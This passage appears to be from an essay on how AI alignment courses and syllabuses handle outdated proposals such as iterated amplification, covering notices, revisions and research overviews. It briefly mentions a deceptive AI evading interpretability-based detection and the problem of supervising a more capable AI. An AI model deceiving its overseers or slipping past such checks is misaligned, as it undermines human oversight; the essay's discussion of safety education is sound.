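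*A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that people copy those who are visibly doing well, and that in alignment these are mostly researchers whose work, like interpretability, is also useful to AI companies. It considers this a problem in itself. If that is right, newcomers may be neglecting unfashionable questions, including some older ones, which is nearly the opposite of being misdirected by old framings.

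Old proposals can also be good teaching material. Anyone who tries to work out how to supervise an AI that knows more than they do will probably reinvent something like amplification, and learning what goes wrong with it saves time. In BlueDot's 2024 session plans, participants explain an approach to a partner from memory, including why it might not work and how much it would help in the best case, and spend half an hour thinking up improvements to debate. Jones found that asking people how they would improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking only what was wrong with it.

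Some people do improve old proposals. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* describes a project that adapts iterated amplification by training a model to break a hard task into pieces that a weaker model can handle, instead of relying on a person to do it. The researchers reward the model when the combined answer is correct. One of their main questions is whether good behavior on the pieces implies good behavior on the whole task, so they are testing the best-known criticism of amplification, which Yudkowsky made to Christiano in 2018. The project would have been harder to think of if courses had dropped amplification because Christiano moved on.

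It would also have taught the habit Turner regretted. Dropping a topic because a respected researcher dropped it is as deferential as taking it up because they did. Ngo's follow-on curriculum, for people who have finished the introductory course, warns that researchers may disagree about how useful a line of work is and encourages readers to form their own views. That's good advice, but beginners need to know what Christiano's doubts were before they can decide whether he was right.

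### Notices, new syllabuses and overviews

The easiest remedy is a notice on the old document. Ngo's late 2022 syllabus now begins with a warning that it is archived and obsolete and a link to the 2023 version. BlueDot's March 2024 session plans begin with a recommendation to use the June ones. But the 2023 interpretability unit was still online in December 2026 with no such warning, so readers had to notice the year in the course's name to tell that it was old.

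Readers can't tell from these notices, or from the label on Nanda's overview of alignment plans, which ideas are out of date. Most of what Ngo assigned in 2022 is still worth reading, but someone who took "obsolete" literally would dismiss the explanation of why goals can differ from rewards along with the claim about prominent research directions.

Revising the syllabus helps everyone who later takes the course. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) reports that the team replaced some readings three months after the previous round, because the field had changed, and added a session on topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge. The organization doesn't always move this fast, and before that it had gone a year, from March 2023 to March 2024, without running the alignment course.

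Other groups maintain surveys of current research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a 2025 report to account for the spread of AI agents and growing misuse. Arb Research published a 2025 overview of technical safety work, with a spreadsheet and the underlying data, and promised to correct errors and omissions that readers reported. Its authors admitted that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind people can already write papers about. A newcomer who chose only from that list would avoid abandoned proposals but might miss early-stage ideas.

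Keeping such a resource current takes a lot of work. When the Atlas team asked for money, they thought the book was about half finished and needed another six months. A supporter argued on Manifund that it was worth the effort because every newcomer otherwise spends hours piecing together the same picture alone. That is plausible, and saving people that time would be worth paying for even if old proposals never misdirected anyone.

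None of these groups seems to have tested whether its remedy changes what people choose to work on. BlueDot measures ratings, attendance and completed projects. Its revised courses have done well on these, but participants could love a course that misdirected them. The closest thing to evidence comes from the psychology experiments on corrections, which suggest that it helps to give people something to replace the old idea.

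In summer 2026, *Week 6* from MAIA, a student group at MIT, covered several newer methods for reading a model's internal activity. It ended with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be only one of several defenses. Anyone who does the week's reading will learn what the methods can do and why Nanda, one of their best-known developers, now expects less from them.
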